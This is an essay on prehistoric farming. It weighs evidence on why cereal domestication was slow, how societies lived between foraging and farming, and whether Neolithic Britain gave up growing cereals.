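The simplest explanation is early harvesting. Cutting a crop before it ripens saves grain, and when Willcox reaped half-green einkorn with flint sickles, only 5 to 20 per cent of the crop fell. With losses of that size, the formula gives a domestication time of about 80 to 360 years. Early harvesting can therefore explain why domestication took centuries rather than decades, but it cannot account for 3,000 years unless people cut nearly everything green every year.

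There is some evidence that they did. Cutting stems leaves a polish on flint. Romana Unger-Hamilton studied this polish on blades from the southern Levant and concluded that people reaped cereals green for some 2,000 years before they began to reap them riper. Hillman and Davies, who report her work, pointed out that the same blades could have cut wild stands, or marsh plants with edible roots, so the polish does not establish how people harvested a sown crop.

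Beating and gathering from the ground slow domestication more, because they push the crop back towards the wild form. A village that reaped in some years and beat in others could have kept its barley at the same stage of domestication indefinitely. Allaby and colleagues found that selection strengthened around 8000 BC, when sickle technology was also changing. It strengthened most steeply in the northern Levant and did not strengthen over time in the southern Levant. This regional difference suggests that the way people worked considerably affected the pace of domestication.

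Reseeding from wild stands could have had as large an effect. Suppose that shattering plants have a handicap of 10 per cent, and that people take 5 per cent of their seed each year from the wild. Tough ears then increase until they make up half the crop, and stay at that level as long as people keep doing this. If people take 10 per cent from the wild, the wild seed cancels out the advantage of tough ears, which never spread. Allaby and colleagues suggest a plateau of this kind, maintained by fallow periods, changing harvest methods and wild seed. It would explain sites where a quarter of the barley or emmer was non-shattering, without assuming that people did anything unusual. Willcox lists drought, disease, pests, fire, grazing, spoiled stores and theft as reasons cultivators might have had to restock.

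Wild pollen would also have slowed domestication, though less strongly, because these plants seldom cross. Willcox cites a report that hot weather can raise crossing rates in einkorn to 10 or 15 per cent, but Hillman and Davies expected wild pollen to cause only a modest delay. Selection on other traits may also have slowed the process. Allaby and colleagues argue that a population can bear only so much selection at once, so if dozens of genes were changing, each could change only slowly.

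The process may also have begun long before anyone farmed. Allaby and colleagues extended their curves backwards and dated the first selection on barley to around 20,000 BC in the southern Levant and about 10,500 BC in the northern Levant. *A re‐evaluation of the domestication bottleneck from archaeogenomic evidence* repeats the conclusion that selection probably began more than ten thousand years before domesticated forms appeared. The camp of Ohalo II, about 23,000 years old, provides some archaeological support. *The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming* reports far more domestic-type scars there than wild plants normally have, and interprets them as traces of a small trial of cultivation, with no evidence that it continued.

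The early dates are less reliable than the estimates of *s* for the periods with remains. They depend on the assumption that the same very weak selection operated for thousands of years for which there are no counts, and doubling *s* from 0.001 to 0.002 would halve the time. Such weak selection also works only in very large populations, because chance overwhelms it in small ones. Allaby and colleagues accept this, and say that the selection may have been caused by widespread gathering rather than cultivation.

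### Do weeds prove cultivation?

All of this assumes that people were sowing cereals during the slow period. Archaeobotanists can't tell this from the ears, because a wild-type crop looks the same whether people sowed it or gathered it from the wild. They have relied heavily on weed seeds instead, and have inferred "pre-domestication cultivation" at more than a dozen sites largely from them. Hillman and Davies coined the term for a brief phase, but *When half is more than the whole* notes that it has since become almost synonymous with a process lasting millennia.

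The weeds are ambiguous evidence, however. Many charred seeds can be identified only to genus, and one genus can include both field weeds and plants of undisturbed grassland. Some of the weeds may also have been food. *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation* found that several grasses which later became common weeds are just as abundant at sites where people were still foragers.

Weide, Green and colleagues (2022), in *A new functional ecological model reveals the nature of early plant management*, avoided part of this problem by looking at how the plants live rather than which species they are. Tilling destroys plants mid-season, so it favours those that flower over a long period or can regrow from broken roots. The team surveyed modern fields and wild cereal stands in Israel, built a model that separates the two by such traits, and applied it to seeds from key early sites. The ancient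 samples resembled untilled wild stands.

The University of Oxford's *A new ecological model to analyse agricultural disturbance throughout the Early Neolithic* presented the result as evidence that the first villages lived off grasslands for more than 1,000 years, and that their cereals did not come from cultivated fields. Weide and colleagues are more careful in their own summary. They rule out regular tillage but describe "low-input exploitation practices", which could include scattering seed or keeping grazing animals away. Both count as cultivation in the sense used here. Sowing on mud left by floods, which Graeber and Wengrow emphasise, would not have required tillage either.

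Willcox's experiments suggest that people had to do some sowing wherever they efficiently reaped the same ground each year. He sowed plots of wild einkorn once, reaped them with sickles, and left them to reseed. By the second year the crop was generally too sparse to be worth harvesting. He cautions that plots in France may not behave like stands in the Near East, and villagers with a large grassland could have reaped a different part of it each year.

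Whitlam and colleagues used the same method in Jordan, and their evidence against yearly tillage comes from only nine samples, two from Sharara and seven from el-Hemmeh. One fell within the tilled range, though that sample probably contained plants from several sources. Whitlam and colleagues conclude that researchers need to redefine pre-domestication cultivation, and suggest that it may have meant protecting stands and occasionally resowing them.

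They also propose a new order of events, in which wetter conditions first produced bigger grains without any genetic change, encouraging people to tend the plants more carefully. In this proposed order, tough, non-shattering ears evolved next, and genes for larger grain spread last. Barley grains at el-Hemmeh were no larger, on any significant measure, after the crop became non-shattering than before. Water cannot be the whole explanation, because the barley at Sharara grew in wetter conditions than the early barley at el-Hemmeh but had smaller grains.

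If regular sowing began late, much of the puzzle about slow domestication disappears. At el-Hemmeh, about 1,200 years separate the wild barley of the early settlement from the domesticated barley of the later one. For domesticated plants to increase from one in a million to 99 per cent in that time, *s* would have to be about 0.015. This is still weak selection, but several times stronger than the estimates Allaby and colleagues obtained by combining sites. However, the later villagers may have brought their seed from somewhere else.

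### Does slowness show choice?

The estimate of 20 to 200 years for domestication applies if people reap a partly ripe crop, sow from that harvest every year, and keep wild seed out. The long delay is good evidence that early cultivators did not do this consistently, but we can't infer much about their reasons from it.

Early farmers can hardly have been refusing domestication itself. Willcox points out that people who harvested before the ears shattered could not have seen which ones would have stayed intact, and that nobody who had never harvested a field of non-shattering ears would know they were useful. Hillman and Davies thought that farmers might notice these ears once they reached 1 to 5 per cent of the crop, and could then have domesticated it within a few years by selecting their seed. Sites where a quarter of the barley was already non-shattering suggest that for a long time nobody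 made that selection.

People could still have chosen the habits that slowed domestication, but even a villager with no opinion about farming as a way of life would have had reason to adopt them. Cutting the crop while it was green saved grain, and returning to wild stands replaced seed. *New evidence for rice harvesting in the early Neolithic Lower Yangtze River* offers a similarly practical explanation for rice. Early growers may not have saved the late harvests for seed, or moved to new plots each year, or kept their rice well away from wild stands, and with so much wild food available they had little reason to farm more intensively.

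This last point does help Graeber and Wengrow's case. Villagers who could restock from wild stands still had wild plants nearby, and if wild food was plentiful, a poor crop was less dangerous. Slow domestication fits their picture of people with something to fall back on, but it does not show whether people valued having that fallback or worked to keep it.

### Slow change and dependence

The formula has no term for how much people depended on cereals. The value of *s* depends on how people harvest and where their seed comes from, and diet affects it only indirectly. If people lived mainly on barley but harvested it by beating the grain into baskets, the crop would stay wild, while others could domesticate a cereal they hardly ate. For this reason, Arranz-Otaegui and Roe (2023) insist on distinguishing domestication, cultivation and agriculture.

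Hebelstrup and colleagues write that established crops have passed a point of no return, because they can no longer thrive in the wild. We can't infer from this when farmers came to depend on the crops. Before 8700 BC, the people of el-Hemmeh lived in a fairly dense settlement of stone and mud buildings and ate wild-type barley along with emmer, pulses, figs and pistachios. We don't know whether they could have got through a year without the barley.

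## How did people live between foraging and farming?

The people of el-Hemmeh were neither simple foragers nor farmers. Smith (2001), in *Low-Level Food Production*, argued that many societies had lived between foraging and farming for thousands of years. Archaeologists used to classify such people as either "complex" hunter-gatherers or "incipient" agriculturalists, which made it look as if almost no one had lived in between.

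Smith, an archaeologist at the Smithsonian Institution, set out the assumptions behind the old division between foraging and farming and rejected all of them. Scholars had assumed that the boundary was thin, that societies crossed it quickly, and that any society in the middle was either on its way across or had stalled. Many also treated the boundary as a "one-way membrane", meaning that societies could not go back to foraging.

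### Smith's middle ground

In Smith's scheme, people begin to produce food when they deliberately intervene in the life of a plant or animal, for instance by weeding, watering, transplanting or sowing. He calls this low-level food production as long as domesticated species supply less than about 30 to 50 per cent of people's annual calories. He divides low-level food producers into those with domesticated species and those without.

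The Owens Valley Paiute of eastern California irrigated wild plants. Each year the men of a community dammed a creek and led the early summer runoff from the mountains through ditches up to four miles long. The water spread over meadows of wild hyacinth, nutgrass and spikerush, which the Paiute ate for their bulbs and tubers. The largest of these plots covered two to four square miles, and nobody planted, tilled or weeded them. The archaeologist Robert Bettinger dated the start of this system to between AD 600 and 1000, and it lasted until the upheavals of 1863. He thought it could not have developed into agriculture unless the Paiute had acquired a highly productive crop such as maize.

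Economies that used domesticated species varied at least as much. The people who used Guilá Naquitz, a cave in southern Mexico, lived almost entirely as foragers but grew domesticated squash. Between about 200 BC and AD 200, the Hopewell communities of eastern North America grew at least four domesticated seed crops and tended about half a dozen other seed plants, but got all their meat from wild animals.

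Smith admits that the upper boundary is hard to draw, and the Nuaulu of Seram, an island in Indonesia, show why. The anthropologist Roy Ellen found that they got 40 per cent of their calories from wild food, 30 per cent from domesticated crops, and 30 per cent from groves of tended sago palm. The palms are neither clearly wild nor clearly domesticated, so whether the Nuaulu count as agricultural depends on how one classifies the palms.

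Ellen also judged that the Nuaulu could live without any domesticated species "without too much difficulty". This comes close to play farming. Ellen could judge this because he was studying about 600 living people in a forest he could survey, and archaeologists seldom know as much about an ancient village.

Smith claims that these economies were stable, "end points and destinations" in their own right. His main evidence is how long they lasted. By his dates, people in Mexico grew domesticated plants for 5,500 years before they had agricultural villages, and they have had such villages for only 4,500 years.

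But the middle ground could have lasted a long time without any one economy in it being stable. The archaeologist Richard MacNeish, who worked in Mexico before Smith, thought that crops gradually came to supply more of the diet over those millennia. If so, the middle ground was a very slow transition, and each generation might not have noticed that it depended on crops a little more than the last. That would fit Harari's account of people drifting into farming. To choose between the two views, archaeologists need to know what share of people's food came from crops at different dates.

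### From first crops to staple crops

The first three rows of this table give Smith's estimates. Smith gives no figure for China, so the last row uses millet dates from Gillis and colleagues.

| Region | First domesticated crops | Staple farming | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Squash, by 8000 BC | Maize, beans and squash, 2500 BC | 5,500 years |
| Eastern North America | Four local seed plants, 3000 BC | Maize, AD 900–1100 | 4,000 years |
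| Southwest Asia | Cereals and pulses | Cereals and pulses | Perhaps 3,000 years or more |
| Northern China | Millets, 4500 BC | Grain-based diets, by 3000 BC | 1,500 years |

Graeber and Wengrow describe a longer delay in China, where people on the northern plains began growing millet around 8000 BC but treated it as a sideline to foraging for about 3,000 years. Their figure starts from the first cultivation, while the table's starts from the first signs of domestication. The gap for rice seems to have been even shorter, since its domestication on the lower Yangtze ended at most a thousand years before grain-based diets were common in East Asia.

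More recent work has undermined Smith's estimate for southwest Asia. He accepted that signs of domestication could appear within several hundred years of regular sowing, so he dated domestication early and saw a long pause after it. But on the later dates that Whitlam and colleagues give for tough ears, much of that pause came before domestication was complete. People there did spend thousands of years between foraging and agriculture, but the cereals they tended or grew were still largely wild for most of that time.

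In eastern North America, the gap starts with one set of crops and ends with another. People domesticated local plants around 3000 BC, but the staple they eventually adopted was maize, which came from Mexico. Smith reports maize in Hopewell gardens, so the delay between growing maize and relying on it was about 700 to 1,300 years. Carbon isotopes in human bone clearly show the later shift to maize, but they would not reveal heavy reliance on the local seed crops, which this measure cannot distinguish from wild plants. Smith allows that some communities may have come close to agriculture with those seed crops before maize became the staple.

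The Mexican figure starts with squash, which probably supplied few calories, so maize is a better test. People began to domesticate maize about 9,000 years ago. In *Early isotopic evidence for maize as a staple grain in the Americas*, Douglas Kennett and colleagues (2020) measured isotopes in skeletons from two rock shelters in Belize. People who died before about 2700 BC had eaten no detectable maize. Over the next 700 years, maize made up around 30 per cent of some individuals' diets, and after 2000 BC it supplied more than 70 per cent.

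This agrees with Smith that maize became a staple thousands of years after people began to domesticate it. But people in Belize went from eating no measurable maize to depending on it within about seven centuries, which does not support a slow rise there over the whole period. The Tehuacan Valley in central Mexico may have had a similar history. *Multi-isotope analysis of mammal bones provides environmental context* reports that maize cultivation began there during a fairly wet period and that intensive farming followed several centuries later. Its isotopes come from deer and rabbits, so they record climate and vegetation, not how much maize people ate.

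In coastal Peru, by contrast, people ate maize, but few relied on it as a staple. *The role of farming and fishing in the rise of social complexity* dates the arrival of maize on the north coast to 4800–4500 BC, but suggests that people there may long have eaten it only at ceremonies or in certain seasons. *Analysis of starch grains trapped in human dental calculus in Áspero, Peru* reports maize starch in every sample of hardened plaque from teeth in burials of 3000–1800 BC at Áspero, a coastal site further south. It also cites isotope measurements from the same valley, which indicate that maize supplied less than 12 per cent of calories.

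The length of these delays is therefore weak evidence that people were choosing not to rely on crops. The maize that reached South America was only partly domesticated, and growers there went on improving it. Early farmers may have treated it as a minor food because it was not yet productive enough to be a staple. The delays do rule out the idea that domesticating a plant soon made people dependent on it, the version of the trap that Smith was attacking.

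### Is farming all or nothing?

The archaeologist Peter Bellwood thinks farming was usually an all-or-nothing commitment. In *First Farmers* (2005), he compares adopting it to Caesar crossing the Rubicon. If he is right, most societies should live almost entirely by foraging or almost entirely by farming.

Researchers have looked for this pattern in the *Ethnographic Atlas* (1967), in which the anthropologist George Murdock estimated how much societies around the world depended on gathering, hunting, fishing, herding and growing crops. In 1982 Eugene Hunn and Nancy Williams examined 200 of these societies and found very few that got between 5 and 45 per cent of their living from crops.

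Smith accepted that the gap was real but not that it applied to prehistory. He argued that by the time anthropologists described these societies, most of those in the middle had taken up farming or been replaced by farmers. The dates make this plausible, since about two thirds of the descriptions in the atlas cover 1900 to 1950 and only 3 per cent cover the time before 1800. But Smith's defence may also support Diamond's argument about competition. If agricultural neighbours displaced or absorbed these societies nearly everywhere, their economies may have been stable only while such neighbours were absent.

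In *Mapping the Middle Ground between Foragers and Farmers*, Denham and Donohue sorted most of the societies in the atlas by region and crop. They placed a society in the middle ground if gathering and cultivation each took more than 15 per cent of its effort. Most of these societies lived in the wet tropics, including lowland South America and the area around New Guinea, or in the Southwest and the Mississippi basin of North America.

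The type of crop made a large difference to how much societies depended on farming. Those that grew mainly cereals got an average of 78 per cent of their living from farming, including herding, compared with 64 per cent for those that relied on root and tree crops. The root and tree crop societies were also spread much more evenly between low and high dependence. Cereals alone do not explain the pattern, because North American maize growers also varied widely. Denham and Donohue think livestock are the most likely explanation. In Africa and Eurasia, animals manured the fields and people grew fodder for them, so keeping animals drew people further into farming. North American farmers kept hunting and fishing for meat.

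Bellwood and Smith may therefore disagree partly because they had different regions in mind. Diamond and Harari also base much of their case on cereal farmers, the group that best fits the all-or-nothing view. But Denham and Donohue warn against reading modern figures back into prehistory. Colonial rule and world trade had already changed many of the societies in the atlas, and it is often unclear how Murdock arrived at his percentages.

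*Let's go fishing* applied a more formal test to 1,290 societies from the same atlas. The researchers first used a computer to group the societies by how similarly they got their food, and the clearest division was between foragers and farmers. A single scale from hunting and gathering to farming accounted for 52 per cent of the variation between societies. Because this left nearly half unexplained, the researchers repeated the analysis with 7 and then 15 groups.

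To decide which groups had mixed economies, the team used entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is divided:

*H* = −Σ *p_i* ln *p_i*

Here *p_i* is the share of a society's living that comes from each of the five activities. *H* is zero if everything comes from one activity, and reaches its maximum, about 1.61, if each activity supplies a fifth. Among the seven groups, the typical crop farmers scored 1.14. A group that combined crops with hunting, gathering and fishing scored 1.42. At the finest level, the team classed five of the fifteen groups as mixed. These five groups made up 25 per cent of the societies, and all of them did some fishing.

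Bellwood's view predicts an empty middle, and a quarter is far from empty. But not all of these are middle-ground economies in Smith's sense. Adding the shares of crops and herding allows a rough comparison with his limit of 30 to 50 per cent.

| Mixed group | Average sources of food | Total from farming |
|---|---|---|
| Herders with crops | 49% herding, 22% crops, 12% hunting, 11% fishing | 71% |
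| Farmers with some fishing | 54% crops, 20% fishing, 13% herding | 67% |
| Farmers with much fishing | 47% crops, almost 40% fishing, 7% herding | 54% |
| Farmers with hunting | 45% crops, 28% hunting, 18% fishing | 45–54% |
| Broadest economy | 35% crops, 25% gathering, 21% hunting, 15% fishing | 35–39% |

Only the broadest economy clearly got less than 50 per cent of its food from farming. Most of the others were agricultural societies that also ate a good deal of wild food, which they could fall back on in a bad year. But many would have struggled to replace half or more of their food if they had given up farming.

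### Seasonal farming in Amazonia

Yearly averages can hide large changes between seasons. Graeber and Wengrow take one of their main examples from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who lived among the Nambikwara of western Brazil in 1938. He reported that the Nambikwara gathered in villages in the rainy season and grew manioc, maize, beans and other crops. In the dry season they left their gardens and split into small bands that hunted and foraged. Chiefs gave orders while the bands were travelling, but had to rely on persuasion and generosity in the villages.

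Graeber and Wengrow see the Nambikwara as people who routinely moved in and out of farming. Their way of life shows that growing crops need not tie a community to one place or one kind of authority. But the Nambikwara went back to gardening every year, and we don't know whether they could have skipped a rainy season's planting.

Some Amazonian crops do make it easier to leave. People planted or protected useful trees among the wild ones, creating forest gardens that kept bearing fruit and nuts with little care. Smith cites work by the anthropologist Emilio Moran which found that after farmers clear a plot, crop it and move on, the forest that grows back contains more useful species than before. A family that returned years later would find food there, whereas an abandoned wheat field soon stops producing any.

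Amazonians also improved the soil. Old settlements have patches of dark earth around them, coloured by charcoal and enriched by food waste, ash and excrement. These soils built up over generations of village life and can stay fertile for centuries. Like the forest gardens, they let people benefit from past work without repeating all of it every year.

The savanna Pumé of Venezuela are mobile foragers who grow manioc as a fallback for when wild food fails, according to *Let's go fishing*. They are not typical of the region's gardeners. Winterhalder and Kennett (2020), in *Seven behavioral ecology reasons for persistence of foragers with cultivars*, largely agree with Smith that foragers could grow a few crops indefinitely, but they report that Amazonian horticultural societies usually get 70 to 80 per cent of their calories from crops. By that measure, most of these societies are agricultural,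 even if their gardening looks relaxed.

Between about AD 500 and 1400, the Casarabe culture built hundreds of large mounds in the Llanos de Mojos, a seasonally flooded savanna in the Bolivian Amazon, and linked them by canals and causeways. In *Maize monoculture supported pre-Columbian urbanism in southwestern Amazonia* (2025), Umberto Lombardo and colleagues found that canals drained the fields in the rainy season and ponds held water for the dry season. They searched 178 soil samples for phytoliths, the microscopic grains of silica that form inside plants. Maize was the only crop they found in the fields and ponds, and they concluded that people grew it year-round.

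Manioc produces few phytoliths, so a lack of them does not rule it out. Isotopes in human bones provide some of the missing evidence. *Stable isotope evidence for pre-colonial maize agriculture and animal management* found that maize was a staple in the Llanos de Mojos and may have been more important than manioc. People may also have domesticated the Muscovy duck partly by feeding it maize.

The Casarabe evidence contradicts Graeber and Wengrow's claim that the peoples of Amazonia never committed themselves to living on crops, because it shows that some committed themselves to a cereal. Forest gardens and seasonal villages are still good evidence that others lived differently, but they do not represent the whole region.

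### Çatalhöyük

Çatalhöyük, on the Konya Plain in central Turkey, poses a similar problem in the Middle East. People lived there in tightly packed houses from about 7100 to 5950 BC, and the settlement may have had as many as 5,000 residents at its height. They grew wheat, barley and pulses and herded sheep and goats. Graeber and Wengrow nevertheless include it among the places where people farmed without committing themselves fully to farming.

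Their case depends on flood-retreat farming, in which people sow seed on mud left by floods. The fresh silt is fertile and needs little tilling, weeding or manuring. The best ground may also shift from year to year, so nobody gains much by claiming a fixed plot. The archaeologist Andrew Sherratt proposed in 1980 that early farmers across western Asia and Europe had worked this way, and Çatalhöyük was one of his main examples.

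Graeber and Wengrow fit the method into a seasonal cycle. In their account, the townspeople sowed in late spring as the floods receded, and the grain ripened in as little as three months. From spring to autumn, some of them moved between pastures with the flocks. In winter, people lived closer together and household ritual became more important. The community would have dispersed and come together again every year, much as the Nambikwara did.

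Ayala, Bogaard and colleagues (2022), in *Resilience and adaptation of agricultural practice in Neolithic Çatalhöyük, Turkey*, tested the idea against river sediments, plant remains and a computer model of the ancient water supply. They found that many small, shallow channels wound between islands of higher ground, rather than a single large river flooding the plain. In the model, the channels overflowed in only about two years out of three, at various times through the winter and spring. The ground away from the water dried out quickly, and beyond about 50 to 110 metres the channels had no effect on the water table.

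The weeds found with the crops are even harder to reconcile with flood-retreat farming. Many were species that germinate in autumn, so people must have sown most of their grain then rather than after a spring flood. Others were kinds that tilling favours, which suggests established fields. Comparison with the weeds of modern farms also suggests that the farmers worked hard to keep the soil fertile.

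Ayala and colleagues conclude that the farmers spread their crops across wet and dry ground. Carbon isotopes in the grain show that wheat and pulses tended to grow in moister places than barley. As the town expanded onto drier land, people replaced one form of barley with another that probably coped better with drought. The team estimates that about 375 hectares of suitable land lay within half an hour's walk, or 0.075 hectares per person for a population of 5,000. If the town relied heavily on crops at its largest, its people must also have farmed more distant fields.

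The economy was flexible, but mostly within farming. Families grew several cereals and pulses, so they could respond to a dry year or a diseased crop by planting something else. This gave them more ways to keep farming, but not necessarily a way to stop. Autumn sowing does not rule out seasonal movement, since herders could still have left with the flocks in spring, but it does undermine the claim that the town lived by an undemanding method that left its people largely uncommitted to farming.

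The history of cattle supports Graeber and Wengrow better. People further east had domesticated cattle well before Çatalhöyük was founded, but its inhabitants hunted aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, until about 6500 BC. They mounted the horns and skulls inside their houses. They already herded sheep and goats, so ignorance of herding cannot explain the delay. They may have valued the hunt and the feasts that followed it, or simply had enough wild cattle nearby. Either way, they took up one part of farming and did without another for centuries. They were growing cereals the whole time, so their choice about cattle does not show that they could have given up crops.

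### Foragers and farmers as neighbours

In all these cases, one community combined foraging and farming. Foragers and farmers can also live side by side in the same region as separate communities. Harari's account suggests this would rarely last, since he expects the farmers to multiply until the foragers have to flee or join them.

For nearly a thousand years, foragers in Estonia and Latvia lived in the same region as people who kept domesticated animals. People of the Corded Ware culture, whose ancestry came partly from the steppe, had brought the animals there in the first half of the third millennium BC. In *Parallel worlds and mixed economies*, Oras, Tõrv and colleagues (2023) compared isotopes from the bones of 49 people with fats preserved in 199 pottery samples. They found milk fat in seven Corded Ware samples but no clear traces of it in the foragers' pots, and nothing in the foragers'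 bones suggested that they had taken up farming.

The newcomers changed more than the foragers did. About a third of the Corded Ware samples contained traces of fish or other aquatic food. One man, buried at Ardu in Estonia with the usual Corded Ware rites, ate food from the land as a child but more from the water, possibly the sea, as an adult. Oras and colleagues describe the Corded Ware economy as mixed. They also report that no securely dated cereal grain in the region is older than the second millennium BC, and that domesticated animals began to dominate the animal remains only around 1000 BC.

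There is less evidence about the foragers than the number of pots suggests, because few of the human skeletons come from the main forager group, and the isotope method can miss foods that people ate in small amounts. The farmers were also unusual in having no crops. They had no large harvest to feed a growing population, and so perhaps little of the advantage in numbers on which Harari's argument relies. The Baltic case shows that foragers could live beside herders for a very long time in a northern forest full of fish and game, but it is weaker evidence about foragers whose neighbours grew wheat on good soil.

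The wetlands of the lower Rhine and Meuse were much closer to cereal farmers. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (2026) analysed DNA from 112 people who lived in the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany between 8500 and 1700 BC. Across most of Europe, farmers of Anatolian descent had replaced 70 to 100 per cent of the local ancestry by 4000 BC. In these wetlands, a population with about half its ancestry from foragers survived about 3,000 years longer than such populations did in most of the continent. Its farmer ancestry came largely from women who joined the local communities.

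The researchers suggest that the rivers, marshes and coast did not suit the full farming system of the Linear Pottery people, who had settled the drier land nearby. Ideas could therefore spread into the wetlands while few people moved there. DNA records descent, so we cannot tell from it how much grain these communities ate. But it shows that they could live near farmers for a very long time, and marry some of them, without being absorbed into the farming population.

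This changed around the middle of the third millennium BC, when migrants of Corded Ware descent mixed with the wetland population. The resulting group used Bell Beaker pottery and had 13 to 18 per cent local ancestry. Some of its descendants crossed to Britain, where, according to *Lasting Lower Rhine–Meuse forager ancestry*, they were the main source of the newcomers who replaced 90 to 100 per cent of the earlier farmers' ancestry.

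## Did Neolithic Britain give up growing cereals?

*Did Neolithic farming fail?* (2012), by the archaeobotanists Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller, argues that cereal growing arrived in Britain at the start of the Neolithic, about 4000 BC, but did not last. In their account, people lived mainly from their herds between about 3300 and 1500 BC, and returned to growing crops on a large scale only in the Middle Bronze Age. If so, when people using Bell Beaker pottery reached Britain around 2450 BC, most of the farmers they replaced may have gone without cereals for several centuries.

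Britain is a good place to look for a reversal. *Holocene fluctuations in human population demonstrate repeated links to food production* (Bevan, Colledge and colleagues, 2017) describes the density of radiocarbon dates from Britain and Ireland as unrivalled in the world.

### Counting dated grains

Archaeologists have often dated charred grain by the pit or posthole where they found it. But a grain is small enough to sink into much older soil, and people have grown cereals across the British Isles for the past 3,500 years, so plenty of later grain could have ended up in Neolithic deposits. At Harlington, west of London, a barley grain from a Neolithic pit turned out to date from after AD 1480. Stevens and Fuller therefore used only crops, nutshells and other edible wild plants that laboratories had dated directly. They summed the dates for crops and wild foods separately and compared the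 two curves.

Stevens and Fuller (2015), in *Alternative strategies to agriculture*, had 760 dates, running from pre-Neolithic foragers to the Bronze Age. They report that about 19 per cent of the dated crop remains came from 500 BC or later.

Their list for south-east England covers 30 sites. No securely identified crop dates to between about 3370 and 2010 BC, but twelve samples of hazelnut shell and crab apple do. At one of the sites, White Horse Stone in Kent, cereal grains from a Neolithic longhouse date to before 3500 BC, and two hazelnut shells from the site date to between 2910 and 2610 BC. Two barley grains from the postholes are younger than 1450 BC, and without direct dates they would have seemed Neolithic.

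Across mainland Britain, the number of radiocarbon dates on crops fell to about 13 per cent of its earlier level, then to a trace over three centuries. Dates on wild plants also fell, to about 30 per cent. Hazelnuts therefore became more important relative to cereals, although people were leaving fewer of both behind. On the Scottish islands, the number of crop dates rose while it fell on the mainland, and dropped only after about 2850 BC.

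### The Scottish objection

In *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?* (2015), Rosie Bishop tested the claim against the plant remains from Scotland. She argued that the importance of crops probably varied locally as well as regionally, and warned against fitting one model to such varied evidence. She listed at least nine sites on the Scottish mainland and six on the islands that she judged to have sizeable amounts of cereal from securely dated Late Neolithic deposits. She also thought that uneven research might have distorted the curve, and that there were too few dates to support it.

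In their reply, Stevens and Fuller reviewed thirteen mainland sites and found only four that clearly had more than ten cereal grains. Tinto Sands had two grains, and its charcoal dates were Bronze Age and Saxon. Lairg, in the Highlands, had 3,546 grains, but the date came from charcoal whose connection with the grain was unclear. The other three large finds dated to between 3400 and 2900 BC, near the start of the supposed gap.

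Stevens and Fuller then added 47 more Scottish dates. The overall pattern hardly changed, but the decline on the mainland now stretched from 3350 to 3000 BC. Two dates on barley from East Lothian also suggested that somebody there may have been growing it between 3000 and 2500 BC. Stevens and Fuller accepted that such sites might reflect either brief reintroductions of cereals or widespread farming on a very small scale. They thought widespread small-scale farming was less likely because cereals remained rare for some 800 years.

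The two sides disagree much less about the islands. At the Braes of Ha'Breck on Wyre, in Orkney, archaeologists excavated a group of buildings from about 3300–3000 BC. One building contained one of the largest finds of Neolithic cereal in Scotland, according to the UHI Archaeology Institute's *Neolithic Research* (2022). Stevens and Fuller said in 2012 that island communities continued to grow cereals, so finds like this do not contradict them, but they do show that "Britain gave up cereals" is too broad.

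Other kinds of evidence could settle how far cultivation continued on the Scottish mainland. ScARF's *4.2 Human Remains* (2012), part of a research framework for Scottish archaeology, notes that the known field systems, traces of tillage and stones for grinding grain tend to date from the later Neolithic. Those on Orkney or Shetland would fit Stevens and Fuller's account, so it matters how many come from the mainland.

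### Farming or archaeologists' habits?

Bishop still disagreed in a second article, *Summed radiocarbon probability distributions from cereal grains* (2015). She wrote that Stevens and Fuller had modified their original interpretation, and that summed dates on cereals are not a suitable measure of how important crops were. In the subtitle, she asks whether the curve of summed dates tracks cultivation or "the 'archaeology of us'", meaning the habits of the people who excavate sites and date the finds.

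The curve counts dates rather than grains. At Stoneyhill Farm, in north-east Scotland, archaeologists found more than 825 grains and obtained two dates, which count the same as dates on two stray grains. A large find without a direct date does not count at all. Carsie Mains, in Perthshire, had 76 cereal grains, but its date came from a hazelnut shell, so in a sum of this kind the site counts as evidence of wild food. An excavator who can afford only one date may reasonably choose the nutshell. If excavators did so often, the curve would show hazelnuts replacing cereals even where people kept eating both.

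How archaeologists date sites can create a false decline. Bevan and colleagues' curve for England and Wales dips in the Roman period, though nobody thinks the population collapsed then. Archaeologists usually date Roman sites by coins and pottery, so they send fewer samples for radiocarbon dating.

Stevens and Fuller answer that the later Neolithic was the great age of monument building and has attracted plenty of research, and that dates on hazelnuts continue through it. This is a good reply to the idea that nobody dug or dated sites of the period, but a weaker one to the idea that people dated the nuts and left the grain undated. Their best evidence against the second idea is Durrington Walls, a large settlement near Stonehenge. Archaeologists excavated it carefully and sampled systematically for plant remains, and none of the cereals they dated was Neolithic. But people gathered there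 for winter feasts, and they may have eaten differently on ordinary farms.

Hazelnut shell is also more likely to survive than grain. People throw the shells on the fire as waste, and charred shell lasts well, whereas grain is food and usually gets charred by accident. The remains therefore overstate the importance of wild food in every period. This bias cannot explain a change between periods unless people also changed how they cooked or disposed of their rubbish, which Bevan and colleagues warn is possible.

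### Ninety-five sites in Wales

*Neolithic Farming and Wild Plant Exploitation in Western Britain* (Treasure, Gröcke and colleagues, 2019) avoids part of the problem by including grain without its own radiocarbon date if other evidence places it in a particular period. The review covers plant remains from 95 Welsh sites of about 4000 to 2200 BC, and leaves out samples that looked contaminated. It dates the start of the Middle Neolithic to around 3400 BC and the start of the Beaker period to around 2500 BC.

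| Period | Sites | Sites with hazelnut shell | Cereal remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Neolithic | 28 | 21 | Grain at 16 sites, with more than 100 grains at three |
| Middle Neolithic | 18 | 17 | Rarer, and never more than 20 pieces at a site |
| Late Neolithic | 22 | 15 | Rarer, and mostly 20 pieces or fewer, but 457 at Capel Eithin |
| Beaker period | 27 | 15 | Rarer, and never more than 20 pieces at a site |

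The decline in cereals therefore appears even when researchers include undated grain. Stray grains from later periods would tend to hide a decline rather than create one.

The sites from different periods are not fully comparable. Four of the Early Neolithic sites had houses, compared with two of the Late Neolithic ones, and more of the later samples come from monuments, graves and mounds of burnt stone. Archaeologists also took five samples or fewer at most sites, and they found more cereals where they took more samples. But pits were the most commonly sampled features in every period, and differences in sampling do not easily explain why the Middle Neolithic sites have plenty of nutshell and hardly any grain.

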